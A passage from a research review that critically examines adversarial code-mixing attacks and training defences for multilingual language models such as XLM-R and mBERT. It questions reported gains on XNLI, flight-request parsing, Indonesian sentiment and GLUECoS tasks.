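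The method raised XLM-R's F1 score on the test tweets from 0.718 to between 0.731 and 0.735, depending on *ε*. Its effect on the development set was smaller and less consistent, with scores of 0.666 without the method and between 0.665 and 0.672 with it. (The team's winning score of 0.753 came from averaging the predictions of many models.) These results suggest a modest benefit on natural text, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to better generalisation from a small training set, not to a special ability to handle switches between languages.

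*Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) applies adversarial training to cross-lingual transfer, treating transfer failures as similar to adversarial examples. If an encoder gives a word and its translation slightly different embeddings, training the model to tolerate small differences in embeddings should help it in the other language. Adversarial training improved transfer in text classification, as did a related method called randomized smoothing.

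*Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) replaces words with French, German or Spanish ones that a multilingual model predicts with high probability, then blends embeddings in random proportions during training. This method also uses the model to choose replacements, but it favours likely words over damaging ones.

### How much switching is too much?

CAT replaces half the phrases in 90% of its training examples, or about 45% of all phrases if each one has a candidate. Other methods replace less of the text. *Bilex Rx* (2023), which concerns machine translation, uses a switching probability of 0.4 on half of the data, or at most 20% of the words. *Low-Resource Machine Translation Training Curriculum Fit for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) uses mixed sentences with 20% to 50% of the words translated.

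Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, argue that too much switching harms cross-lingual transfer because it removes the context a model needs to understand the new words. A model can easily work out that *les* means "the" in "All les services were great." It has less context in "todas les services waren great", where only two English words remain. But too little switching gives the model few chances to connect words across languages.

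One method starts with easy mixtures and makes them harder. It first trains a model on English and estimates how much each word contributes to the model's prediction. It then switches words into another language, starting with the least important, which reverses the order used in the IndoRobusta attack. The share of switched words starts at zero and rises, for example by 10 percentage points at a time, whenever the model stops improving on the development set.

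The program also returns to easier mixtures to prevent catastrophic forgetting. At stage *k*, it draws data from stage *i* with a probability proportional to *e*^(*i*−*k*). After several stages, about 63% of the data comes from the current stage, 23% from the one before and the rest from earlier ones.

Li and colleagues compared several versions of the method on PAWS-X, a test in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table gives mBERT's average accuracy in six languages other than English.

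| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 80.0 |
| Random switching | 84.8 |
| Gradual, with one embedded language per sentence | 85.2 |
| Gradual, with difficulty measured by the share of switched words | 85.4 |
| Hard mixtures first | 85.7 |
| Full method, easy mixtures first | 86.3 |

This is weaker evidence against heavy switching than the paper suggests. Random switching was 1.5 points worse than the full method but 4.8 points better than no switching. The full method ends by switching every word it can, so the results are better evidence on when to use heavy mixtures than on whether to use them. Even starting with the hard examples did better than random switching, so the easy-to-hard order explains only part of the gain. The test sentences were also monolingual, and a different amount of switching might work best against attacks.

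Clearer evidence shows that leaving out mixed text can do harm, at least in the pre-training of larger models. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 times as much English as Chinese. When the documents containing natural code-mixing were replaced with documents without any, benchmark scores fell by about 5 points, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 40.5 to 66.0.

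Tan and Joty's main results use only one value of *ρ*, and it stays the same throughout training. Raising it gradually from a low value would be easy to test.

### Newer training methods

Newer work seems to have moved away from using attacks to generate training data. Methods from 2025 and 2026 typically choose language switches by word class, by a schedule, or by having a large language model write the mixed text, rather than by the loss of the model being trained.

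*Lost in the Mix*, for example, chooses which words to switch by word class. It reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 14,600 examples in which English nouns had been switched into Arabic, French, German or Chinese. The model was given an English sentence and its translation and trained to write the mixed sentence. This recovered part of the accuracy that the model lost on mixed test questions. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) varies both the proportion of switched words and where switches may occur, with some versions switching only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

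Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, used a large language model to insert language switches into English, Dutch and Chinese text. They trained small models first on text with switched words, then on text with switched sentences and finally on monolingual documents. These models did better on a standard set of tests than models trained without mixed text. This schedule ends with no mixing, whereas that of Li and colleagues ends with as much as possible, so researchers still don't agree on how the amount of mixing should change during training.

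*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) does use feedback from the model, but to train it to mix languages in its own reasoning about mathematics problems. The method starts by translating 30% of the steps in English solutions into the language of the question. Reinforcement learning then gives a correct answer a reward of 1, or 1.1 if the reasoning also contains the intended amount of that language. This reward encourages a planned level of mixing in the model's output, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the mixed input that the model handles worst.

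## Which attacks does a trained model withstand?

Tan and Joty tested CAT on XLM-R base, whose accuracy on XNLI was only 3.53% when Bumblebee could use all fifteen languages. After CAT, the model classified 50.21% of the same adversarial examples correctly. When they ran Bumblebee again on the CAT-trained model, the model's accuracy fell to 12.63%.

The table gives the percent accuracy of four versions of XLM-R base. The English-only version had no special training. The translate-train version also trained on whole-sentence translations into the languages CAT sampled. DANN is an older method for making a model treat different kinds of input alike, in this case different languages.

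| Test | English only | Translate-train | DANN | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 74.06 | 77.25 | 51.86 | 77.10 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 35.10 | 75.46 |
| Fixed adversaries, fifteen languages | 3.53 | 29.44 | 33.45 | 50.21 |
| Fresh attack, fifteen languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 6.54 | 12.63 |
| Fresh attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 16.02 | 58.58 |
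| Fresh attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 17.52 | 48.20 |
| Fresh attack, Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 12.05 | 49.14 |
| Fresh attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 7.06 | 38.16 |

### Fixed adversaries and fresh attacks

Bumblebee made the fixed adversaries by attacking the English-only model, so that model has the same score in both fifteen-language rows. Another model makes different mistakes, so some of these sentences won't fool it even if it is no better at handling mixed languages.

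*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) shows that in English question answering, an attack can do much more damage to the model it was chosen against than to another model. One of the paper's attacks, AddAny, searches for ten words of gibberish that mislead a model when added to the paragraph. The F1 score of a model called BiDAF fell from 75.5 on the original paragraphs to 4.8 with gibberish chosen against it, but only to 57.1 with gibberish chosen against a different model, Match-LSTM. Neither model had been trained against attacks.

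Therefore, CAT probably didn't cause all of the rise from 3.53% to 50.21%. Tan and Joty could have measured the part it didn't cause by fine-tuning XLM-R base on English again, with a different random order of examples, and testing it on the same fixed adversaries, but they don't report such a test.

The results for DANN show how misleading fixed adversaries can be. Despite its name, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) doesn't train on adversarial examples. It adds a component that predicts an input's language, and it trains the encoder to make that component fail. On the fixed adversaries, DANN scored 33.45%, more than nine times the English-only model's score and higher than translate-train. Under the fresh attack with fifteen languages, it scored 6.54%, slightly below translate-train, and with Swahili alone it scored less than half as high as the English-only model.

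A score of 33.45% is also almost exactly what random guessing would give on XNLI. Guessing looks good on fixed adversaries because the original model got most of them wrong, and a guesser gets a third of those right. DANN's accuracy on unaltered text had fallen to 51.86%, so it seems to have lost much of its ability to do the task.

A bad model can look robust even under a fresh attack. A program that always answered "neutral" would keep 33% accuracy under any attack, much higher than CAT's 12.63%, because no change to the input could alter its answer. Robust accuracy is therefore only meaningful alongside clean accuracy, where CAT does well.

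CAT's accuracy under the fresh fifteen-language attack is 1.8 times that of translate-train, and Tan and Joty describe the gain in similar terms. The difference is less impressive when measured in errors, which fall from 92.96% to 87.37%. That is a difference of about 280 of the 5,010 test examples, too many to be explained by the choice of test examples. But Tan and Joty report only one result for each method, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they retrained the models.

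The score a very good model would get is also hard to estimate. When Jia and Liang gave people paragraphs from another of their attacks, AddSent, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. AddSent uses the worst result from up to five versions of each example, so it can count mistakes unrelated to the attack. With one version, the score fell by only 3.4 points. Mistranslations could also keep a perfect model well below 100% under Bumblebee, although they are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 77.10% and 12.63%.

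### How much comes from the translations?

Training on other languages helps with mixed sentences even when no training sentence is mixed. Comparing CAT with translate-train separates that benefit from whatever the mixing adds. The table divides CAT's improvement over the English-only model into these two parts, in percentage points.

| Test | English only to translate-train | Translate-train to CAT |
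|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 3.19 | −0.15 |
| Different languages | 5.92 | 3.45 |
| Fixed adversaries | 25.91 | 20.77 |
| Fresh, fifteen languages | 3.51 | 5.59 |
| Fresh, Swahili | 11.99 | 8.05 |
| Fresh, Hindi and Urdu | 11.51 | 7.57 |
| Fresh, Filipino | 7.41 | 4.77 |
| Fresh, Indonesian and Filipino | 8.40 | 4.93 |

Whole translations account for about 60% of the improvement in the attacks with one or two embedded languages. Mixing languages contributes more than whole translations only in the fifteen-language attack, where both gains are small. A developer worried about users who mix English with Swahili would benefit most from adding some Swahili training data. Mixing the two languages would then bring a further useful gain.

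Tan and Joty point out that CAT did not reduce clean accuracy, unlike adversarial training in some earlier work. The rise from 74.06% to 77.10% isn't a benefit of mixing, though, because translate-train achieved it too. On the development set CAT was instead slightly ahead, with 77.13% to translate-train's 76.99%, so the two methods are effectively equal on ordinary text.

CAT and translate-train may differ in more than mixing. CAT trains the model once on each of ten versions of every example. Translate-train probably has three versions of each example, one in English and two translated, and 60,000 training steps would show the model each version about three times. Some of CAT's advantage could come from its greater variety. Translate-train with nine different translations per example would be a fairer comparison.

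### Languages missing from the training data

Tan and Joty used Filipino and Indonesian to check whether CAT had just adapted the model to its training languages. CAT's training data contains neither language, and both belong to the Austronesian family, which XNLI doesn't cover. XLM-R had seen both in pre-training, so they were new to the model only for this task.

CAT raised accuracy by 12.18 points when the embedded language was Filipino, which CAT had never used. The gain with Swahili, where the English-only model started at about the same level, was 20.04 points, so roughly three fifths of the benefit carried over to Filipino. Nearly the same share carried over for translate-train.

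Tan and Joty conclude that CAT encourages the model to represent meaning in a way that depends less on the language. The model may instead have learned to rely on the English around words it can't interpret. CAT replaces only half of the phrases in a mixed sentence on average, so the remaining English is often enough to find the answer. Replacing the Filipino words with invented ones could separate these explanations. If CAT helped just as much with invented words, the gain would have little to do with understanding Filipino.

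An attack that replaces nearly every English word with a Filipino one would also be informative, because the model could no longer rely on English. To succeed, it would have to do the task using the Filipino words.

### Premise and hypothesis in different languages

Tan and Joty also tested the trained models on pairs in which the premise and hypothesis are in different languages but neither is mixed. The English-only model had lost about 8 points on this test. Compared with unaltered text, translate-train lost 5.24 points and CAT lost 1.64. This is some of the best evidence that CAT teaches more than resistance to its own substitutions, because the sentences come from professional translators. They contain none of the broken phrases that a word aligner produces, and no search has picked out those with mistranslations.

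However, CAT also gives the model practice at this skill, since its training pairs often combine, for example, a partly Spanish premise with a partly Swahili hypothesis. Tan and Joty don't say whether translate-train ever pairs sentences in different languages, but its larger loss suggests that it usually doesn't. If so, adding pairs such as an entirely Spanish premise with an entirely Swahili hypothesis to translate-train might achieve the same result without mixing languages inside sentences.

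The test also covers only the languages in the training data, so it can't show that CAT makes a model better at comparing, for example, an Indonesian premise with a Filipino hypothesis.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

Tan and Joty also looked at how the trained models represent sentences. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that XLM-R base produces at the marker that opens the input, in the last layer before the classifier. They then plotted the sentences on a flat map using t-SNE, a technique designed to keep sentences with similar numbers close together, and coloured each point by language.

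In t-SNE plots of the English-only model's representations, the Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed separate clusters. Averaging the representations over each whole sentence made the clusters even clearer. With CAT, t-SNE was much less successful at separating the languages. The researchers take this as a sign that CAT makes the representations more language-invariant, meaning that they contain less information about which language a sentence is in.

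The plots only weakly support that reading. t-SNE discards most of the information in the 768 numbers, so languages that overlap in the plots may still be easy to tell apart in the full representation. Training a simple classifier to identify the language from all 768 numbers would be a more direct test. The plots also use single sentences, although the models had learned to process pairs.

More importantly, a representation can hide a sentence's language and still be useless. DANN trains an encoder to hide the language, and its version of XLM-R was the worst of the four on ordinary text. The representation should place a sentence near its own translation, rather than near just any sentence in another language. A map coloured by language can't show whether it does. Counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation would be better evidence. The different-language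 test comes closer to measuring this than the map does, because the model has to use the meaning of both sentences.

### Flight requests

Birshert and Artemova pre-trained models on mixed requests and tested them against both of their attacks. The pre-training roughly doubled the share of requests parsed completely correctly by models that had learned the task only in English. For models that had learned it in all seven languages, the share rose by about 15% in relative terms.

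These gains start from low accuracy. Applied to the averages before the defence, they would raise the English-only models from 5% to almost 10% under the word-level attack and from 10% to 20% under the phrase-level one. The seven-language models would rise from 14% to about 16% and from 35% to about 40%. That is still well below the 83% of requests the seven-language models parsed correctly without an attack, so the figures don't support the claim in Birshert and Artemova's abstract that the pre-training keeps accuracy on mixed requests comparable to that on monolingual ones.

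The mixed pre-training sentences were built from aligned translations, while the word-level attack uses a translation model, so the gain under this attack means that the defence isn't limited to the exact replacements the encoder saw. The generalisation is modest, though, because the two sources probably produce many of the same words.

The defence did some harm in the dataset's Asian languages, Japanese and Chinese. Under both attacks, it made intent recognition slightly worse in these languages and slightly better in the others. Under the phrase-level attack, it also made slot labelling slightly worse in Japanese and Chinese, but considerably better in the European languages. Even without an attack, the defended English-only models lost some accuracy on Japanese and Chinese intents.

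Birshert and Artemova don't explain these losses, but word order may be part of the reason. The mixed sentences put Japanese words into English order, so the encoder is trained on Japanese unlike that in real requests. Portuguese words in English order look much more like ordinary Portuguese. If this is right, Hindi and other languages whose word order is unlike that of English could show similar losses.

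### Indonesian texts

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five models under each of the three training schedules that Adilazuarda and colleagues compared. The mixed accuracy in the first row is the original accuracy minus the average loss they report.

| Training | Emotion, original | Emotion, mixed | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 72.0 | 60.4 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
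| Mixed texts only | 54.1 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 91.7 |
| Original, then mixed | 69.4 | 67.4 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| Both together | 73.3 | 65.8 | 92.4 | 90.8 |

Training on both together looks like the best choice. It raised accuracy on mixed texts by 5.5 points for emotion and 3.2 points for sentiment, and it slightly raised accuracy on the original texts. The slight rise may have come from longer training, which lasted up to 15 epochs instead of the original 5 or 10.

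After training only on mixed texts, the smaller of the two IndoBERT models correctly classified the sentiment of 93.51% of mixed texts but only 45.10% of the Indonesian originals. The mixed test texts must be fixed adversarial examples made against some other model, because a fresh attack leaves a text unchanged if the model already misclassifies it, and so can never raise the model's accuracy. The gains in the table therefore have the same weakness as CAT's 50.21%.

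One likely reason for the poor result on Indonesian is that the attack often translates sentiment words such as *kecewa* (disappointed). A model trained only on the attack's output rarely sees these words in Indonesian, so it has little chance to learn how they relate to the label.

The unchanged texts may have caused another problem. The attacked model got these texts wrong, so in the mixed data, a text without foreign words tends to be one whose obvious label is incorrect. A model could learn to avoid the obvious label whenever a text is entirely in Indonesian. This shortcut would raise accuracy on mixed test texts made in the same way and lower it on the originals. It would fit the result for XLM-R base, which trained on the originals and then on the mixed texts, and scored 93.87% on mixed texts but 68.08% on originals. Adilazuarda and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which they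 could test by leaving the unchanged texts out of both sets.

### Misspelling, romanisation and paraphrase

None of these three papers tests its trained models on misspellings, paraphrases or words written in a different script. Tan and Joty ran an attack that used Hindi in Latin letters, but only against models without CAT. CAT normally trains on Hindi in Devanagari, and the two spellings of a Hindi word share no characters. CAT might still help by making the model more tolerant of unfamiliar words, but there is no direct evidence either way.

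In English question answering, adversarial training helped a model withstand the attack it was trained on, but helped only slightly against a variant of that attack. The attack, AddSent, ends a paragraph with a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on such paragraphs, its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Against this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the retraining. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

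More varied training data helped with this problem. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes the failure to AddSent's predictable sentences, which a model can recognise by superficial clues. It reports a 36.46% improvement on AddSent from training on more diverse distracting sentences and changing the model, but the model remained vulnerable to some changes, such as distractors that use antonyms. CAT's random mixtures are also varied, which is a reason to expect CAT to cause less of this kind of overfitting, at least within code-mixing.

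Training a model on small changes to its embeddings doesn't seem to make it much more robust to other kinds of attack. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT this way and then tested it on AddSent, which adds distracting sentences to the passages. The trained model had the best scores, but mainly because it had improved on ordinary questions. It gained little resistance to the distracting sentences.

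### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Protection against one perturbation family can also make a model more vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple artificial task. The label *y* is either 1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, *x*₀, which usually equals *y*, and *d* weak features, where *d* is large. Each weak feature averages *ηy*, where *η* is a small number proportional to 1/√*d*, but varies a lot from example to example.

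One attacker may shift every feature by up to 2*η*. This is enough to reverse the average of each weak feature, but too little to change the sign of *x*₀. A different attacker may change the features by a total of 2. This attacker can flip *x*₀, but hardly affects the sum of all the weak features. A classifier that uses only *x*₀ therefore withstands the many small shifts and fails against the single large change. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. If *R*(*f*; *S*) is the error rate of a classifier *f* against an attacker who may make any change in *S*, the theorem is

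$$\frac{R(f;S_{\text{small}})+R(f;S_{\text{large}})}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}$$

where *S*_small contains the small shifts to every feature and *S*_large the changes with a total of 2. No classifier can do better on average than one that always gives the same answer.

In experiments on real images, Tramèr and Boneh found a less severe conflict. Training a model against several kinds of change at once usually raised its error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each one alone. When they trained a model against three kinds of change to images of handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was only about 50%. The model had seemed robust until they used attacks that don't rely on gradients, because training had made the gradients misleading without removing the weakness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says some of their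 other accuracies may also be too high, because they don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points.

The theorem concerns numerical changes and doesn't apply to text, but a similar conflict could easily arise in code-mixed text. A model that ignores small spelling differences should handle misspellings better, yet such differences sometimes distinguish words of two languages. Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023), in *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, give the example of the Hindi *yar* (friend) and the English "year".

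Mamta and colleagues use Soundex, a system that encodes words by their sound. It keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns most of the other consonants into digits. *Acha*, *achha* and *acchha*, three spellings of a Hindi word for "good" or "okay", all become A200. But different words can also share a code, as *yar* and "year" do with Y600. The model is therefore given both the word and its code, and trained to fill in hidden words and codes from the context.

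Mamta and colleagues tested a Soundex-based defence on real Hindi-English text with the spelling attack from AdvCodeMix, using both fixed adversarial examples and new attacks. They report smaller drops in performance than for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa. The defence works better against some spelling changes than others. Soundex gives *mafi* and *mafii* the same code, but it keeps the first letter, so *bhalo* and *valo* have different codes. It also doesn't connect a word with its translation. Mamta and colleagues didn't use the translation step of AdvCodeMix, so their results cover spelling in code-mixed text and provide little evidence about switches between languages.

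AdvCodeMix can translate and misspell words in the same sentence. Tramèr and Boneh found that combining small changes to pixels with small rotations or shifts of the image could cause more errors than either alone, even in a model trained against both. CAT would be an obvious candidate for a similar test with misspelled translations.

### Training on real spelling errors

Spelling mistakes differ between languages, so training on English ones may not help elsewhere. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) studied this with XLM-R base in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*. They collected errors and corrections from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted the errors into test sets, including the flight requests that Birshert and Artemova used. Language experts checked whether the results were realistic, and the researchers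 left out Chinese and Japanese because they fell short of the required 95%.

Robust Contrastive Pretraining continues the encoder's pre-training on sentences paired with their corrected versions. It trains the encoder to give the two versions similar vectors and unrelated sentences different ones. The table shows F1 scores for finding slots in flight requests that contain errors, averaged over five languages.

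| Training | F1 with errors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary XLM-R base | 62.30 |
| Pre-training on the sentence pairs, without the similarity step | 67.47 |
| Robust Contrastive Pretraining | 67.45 |
| Synthetic errors added to the English task data | 74.62 |
| Robust Contrastive Pretraining and synthetic errors | 80.68 |

Training on English task data with errors helped more than pre-training on real errors in many languages, so robustness to spelling errors transfers between languages to some extent. The similarity step made no difference here by itself. The best combination also raised F1 on requests without errors from 71.45 to 84.07, so much of the improvement was general. But the gap between clean and misspelled requests shrank from 9.15 points to 3.39. On XNLI with errors, the gain was only 0.68 points.

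Cooper Stickland and colleagues inserted errors at random, so these are average results, not worst-case ones. They also didn't test the trained models on code-mixed sentences, which would have been the counterpart of testing CAT on misspellings. Their pre-training pairs include some paraphrases, but their test sets mainly contain single-word errors, so the results don't show whether the paraphrases helped.

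### Newer tests

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests much larger models on typing errors, which it simulates using each language's keyboard layout. The 18 open models come from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Both small and large models lost noticeable accuracy, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust. Training the models to follow instructions improved their results on clean text but could make them more sensitive to typing errors. The study didn't involve code-mixed training, but its results suggest that using a larger model won't solve the problem of misspellings.

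*Synthetic Data Generation and Joint Learning for Robust Code-Mixed Translation* (2024) argues that code-mixed training data alone isn't enough for a translation system, because real code-mixed text contains so many typos, slang words and phonetic spellings. It aims to build a system that handles both the mixing and this noise.

The dataset in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) would be well suited to testing transfer between different kinds of mixing. It contains Romanian news sentences mixed with English, German, French or Italian in four ways: replacing random words, key phrases or grammatical units, or having a language model write the whole mixed sentence. In classifying sentences as satire or factual news, Gemma 4 31B, an open model, had a macro-F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for the two classes)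 of 68.1% without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 77.5% on the generated test sentences and 72.6% on 391 sentences that had passed a human check.

Fine-tuning also taught the model about Romanian satire and made it better at giving answers in the required format, so the mixed sentences may explain only part of the improvement. The lower score on the checked sentences may not mean that the model had adapted to bad mixing, since those sentences come from only 50 originals. Fine-tuning on three of the four methods and testing on the fourth would test more directly whether training on some kinds of artificial mixing prepares a model for another.

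## Does the training help with text that multilingual people write?

Tan and Joty consider it "reasonable to expect" that a model robust to their attacks will also do better on real code-mixing. Birshert and Artemova describe the same benefit of their pre-training as "only a hypothesis". Neither paper tests this. Birshert and Artemova had no natural requests to test on, and Tan and Joty evaluate CAT only on XNLI sentences and on sentences that Bumblebee made from them.

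For natural language inference, a test set of naturally code-mixed text did exist in *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of Hindi-English and Spanish-English text. One of its tasks is to decide whether a statement follows from a Hindi-English conversation or contradicts it. Tan and Joty could have run their English-only, translate-train and CAT models on this task after reducing the models' three labels to two. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because the task has only 130 test examples. For a model that gets 60% of them right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain of that size.

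The studies below don't test CAT either. They train models on text in which a program switched languages at random, by a grammatical rule or by imitating real speakers, but never because a switch had fooled a model. CAT also chooses its switches almost at random, so these results are relevant to it, but they are less relevant to training on the output of a real adversarial search.

### The dialect precedent

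Tan and Joty base their expectation on earlier work about English dialects whose speakers use different word endings from Standard English. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) changed how text is split into pieces before the model processes it, rather than relying on adversarial training. Its method, Base-Inflection Encoding, splits each inflected noun, verb or adjective into its base form and a symbol for the grammatical ending. "Took" becomes "take" plus a symbol for the past tense. If somebody writes "she take it yesterday", the model still receives "take", and only the symbol differs.

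This made BERT, the English model on which mBERT is based, much more robust to an attack that changes word endings. Its accuracy on English inference under attack rose from 58.7% to 76.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than half a percentage point.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on real dialects, using interviews with African Americans and posts from a Singaporean computer forum. They had no labelled tasks in these dialects, so they measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives hidden words a higher probability. After some further training on Standard English, the model with the new encoding had a pseudo-perplexity 35% to 50% lower than the ordinary model's. The improvement seems specific to dialect text, because the new encoding did slightly worse than the ordinary one on Standard English. This makes it less likely that the figure was lower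 only because the extra grammatical symbols are easy to predict.

This is decent evidence that a model can become robust to artificial and natural variation at the same time. The evidence doesn't apply very well to CAT, because the encoding relies on a built-in rule that all forms of a verb have the same base, including forms that no attack has used. CAT has no such rule and must learn from examples, which normally don't include Hindi in Latin letters.

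With either encoding, pseudo-perplexity was much higher on the Singaporean posts than on the African American interviews. Tan and colleagues think this is partly because Singaporeans use borrowed words and particles such as *lah* and *lor*. These are the part of the dialect that most resembles code-mixing, and splitting off word endings does not help with them.

Tan and colleagues also tested adversarial fine-tuning, which is much more similar to CAT and trains a model for one more epoch on text with randomly sampled changes to word endings. They don't report how it affected the results on dialects. Under attack, it gave 83.87% accuracy on the genres in the training data and 75.77% on other genres. They conclude that it is less useful for new kinds of text. However, the first figure looks like an error because it is slightly higher than the model's 83.86% without an attack.

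### Natural and synthetic mixing

Santy and colleagues compared natural and synthetic mixing in 2021. They continued mBERT's pre-training separately on three kinds of sentences, using 100,000 of each. In the first kind, a program had swapped words for their aligned translations, much as CAT does with phrases. The second kind followed the equivalence constraint, and the third was real posts from Twitter and online forums. They then trained and tested each model on eleven GLUECoS datasets, with five runs for each.

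The table gives percentage scores for six of the datasets and the average for all eleven. "Names" means finding the names of people, places and organisations.

| Task | No extra pre-training | Swapped words | Grammatical mixing | Natural mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Spanish-English | 67.81 | 68.07 | 68.64 | 68.51 |
| Sentiment, Hindi-English | 58.42 | 58.08 | 57.90 | 58.25 |
| Names, Spanish-English | 59.50 | 59.39 | 59.88 | 60.46 |
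| Names, Hindi-English | 75.55 | 76.53 | 76.86 | 76.86 |
| Question answering, Hindi-English | 71.95 | 70.53 | 70.11 | 73.54 |
| Inference, Hindi-English | 63.25 | 62.94 | 55.19 | 60.00 |
| Average of eleven datasets | 75.68 | 75.72 | 75.03 | 75.76 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that natural mixing helps most, but their evidence is weak. On average, natural mixing was less than a tenth of a point better than either swapped words or no extra pre-training. It was best or tied for best among the three kinds on six of the eleven datasets.

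The largest differences come from the smallest test sets. Question answering has 63 test questions, so the 1.6-point gain from natural mixing amounts to about one question, and the standard deviation between runs was 3.9 points. The 8-point loss on inference after grammatical mixing is about ten examples, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Excluding the inference task, natural mixing is 0.4 points better on average than no extra pre-training. The gain in finding Hindi-English names is more reliable, because the standard deviations there are only about half a point, but grammatical mixing did just as well on that task.

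For Hindi, the natural sentences also had an advantage unrelated to mixing. They came from Twitter and forums, and much of the test data is also from social media, while the synthetic sentences came from a general collection of translations that includes news and legal text. The Spanish comparison is fairer because both kinds of sentence seem to come from the same Twitter collection. Averaged over the four Spanish-English datasets, natural mixing scored only 0.1 points higher than grammatical mixing, and both scored about half a point higher than no extra pre-training.

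Khanuja and colleagues had earlier used far more synthetic text. They trained mBERT on 2 million generated sentences for Hindi-English, or 8 million for Spanish-English, and then on 93,000 real ones, with ten passes through each set. The adapted model did better than ordinary mBERT on nine of the eleven datasets, and its average score across all eleven was 0.9 points higher. Its score rose from 74.96 to 78.21 for Hindi-English names and from 66.03 to 69.31 for Spanish-English sentiment. On question answering, its score fell from 71.96 to 68.01, which is again a difference of two or three questions.

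Less than 5% of this text was natural, but it came last in training, and Khanuja and colleagues don't report a model trained only on the synthetic part. Santy and colleagues used about the same amount of natural text with no synthetic text, and gained only 1.3 points on Hindi-English names and 0.7 on Spanish-English sentiment. Khanuja and colleagues gained 3.3 points on both. The millions of synthetic sentences therefore probably helped, although the two groups may also have trained for different numbers of passes.

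### How much of the benefit comes from the mixing?

A model that trains on mixed text also sees more of the two languages and of the subjects the text covers. To separate the effect of mixing from the effect of this extra exposure, researchers would need to train another model on the same material without mixing it. Comparing CAT with translate-train makes this possible, but neither Santy and colleagues nor Khanuja and colleagues report a similar comparison.

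Li and Murray (2022), in *Language Agnostic Code-Mixing Data Augmentation by Predicting Linguistic Patterns*, made a different comparison that is almost as informative. They trained mBERT to classify the sentiment of Hindi-English tweets, using 3,000 natural tweets and 30,000 synthetic examples. The program that made the synthetic examples followed simple rules and adjusted the amount of Hindi to match the Code-Mixing Index of real tweets. Despite the paper's title, it didn't learn where people switch languages.

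In one version, the program translated random phrases of English text into Hindi. In another, it replaced English words with the same meaningless marker every time. Li and Murray also tested both versions on Spanish-English and Malayalam-English text. The table gives the weighted F1 score, in which each class counts in proportion to its size.

| Test language pair | Natural examples only | With Hindi phrases added | With the marker added |
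|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi-English | 0.5505 | 0.5860 | 0.5853 |
| Spanish-English | 0.4956 | 0.5053 | 0.5061 |
| Malayalam-English | 0.6703 | 0.7202 | 0.7221 |

The marker helped as much as real Hindi, even on Hindi-English tweets. Learning Hindi words can't explain that, or why Hindi phrases helped with Malayalam-English text. Extra passes over the natural tweets don't explain the gain either, since a model that went through them five times as often without synthetic examples scored 0.5518.

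Li and Murray conclude that the model learned the pattern of switching rather than the meaning of the words. The synthetic examples are English sentences with sentiment labels and some words replaced, so a simpler possible explanation is that the model learned more about sentiment in English and used this on the English part of mixed tweets. Adding the same 30,000 examples with no words replaced would have tested this, but they don't report doing so.

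Another of their results fits the simpler explanation. The score was 0.5786 when the marker replaced nouns, 0.5723 when it replaced verbs, and 0.5633 when it replaced adjectives. Adjectives such as "great" and "awful" often carry the sentiment, so a model learns less about sentiment from an example without them. However, the differences are small, and scores in similar experiments varied by about 0.01 from run to run.

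Natural examples helped much more than synthetic ones. Training on 14,000 natural tweets instead of 3,000 raised the score from 0.5505 to 0.6543, a gain almost three times as large as that from 30,000 synthetic examples. Synthetic data helped most when natural data was very scarce, raising the score from 0.3062 to 0.4743 with only 100 natural tweets.

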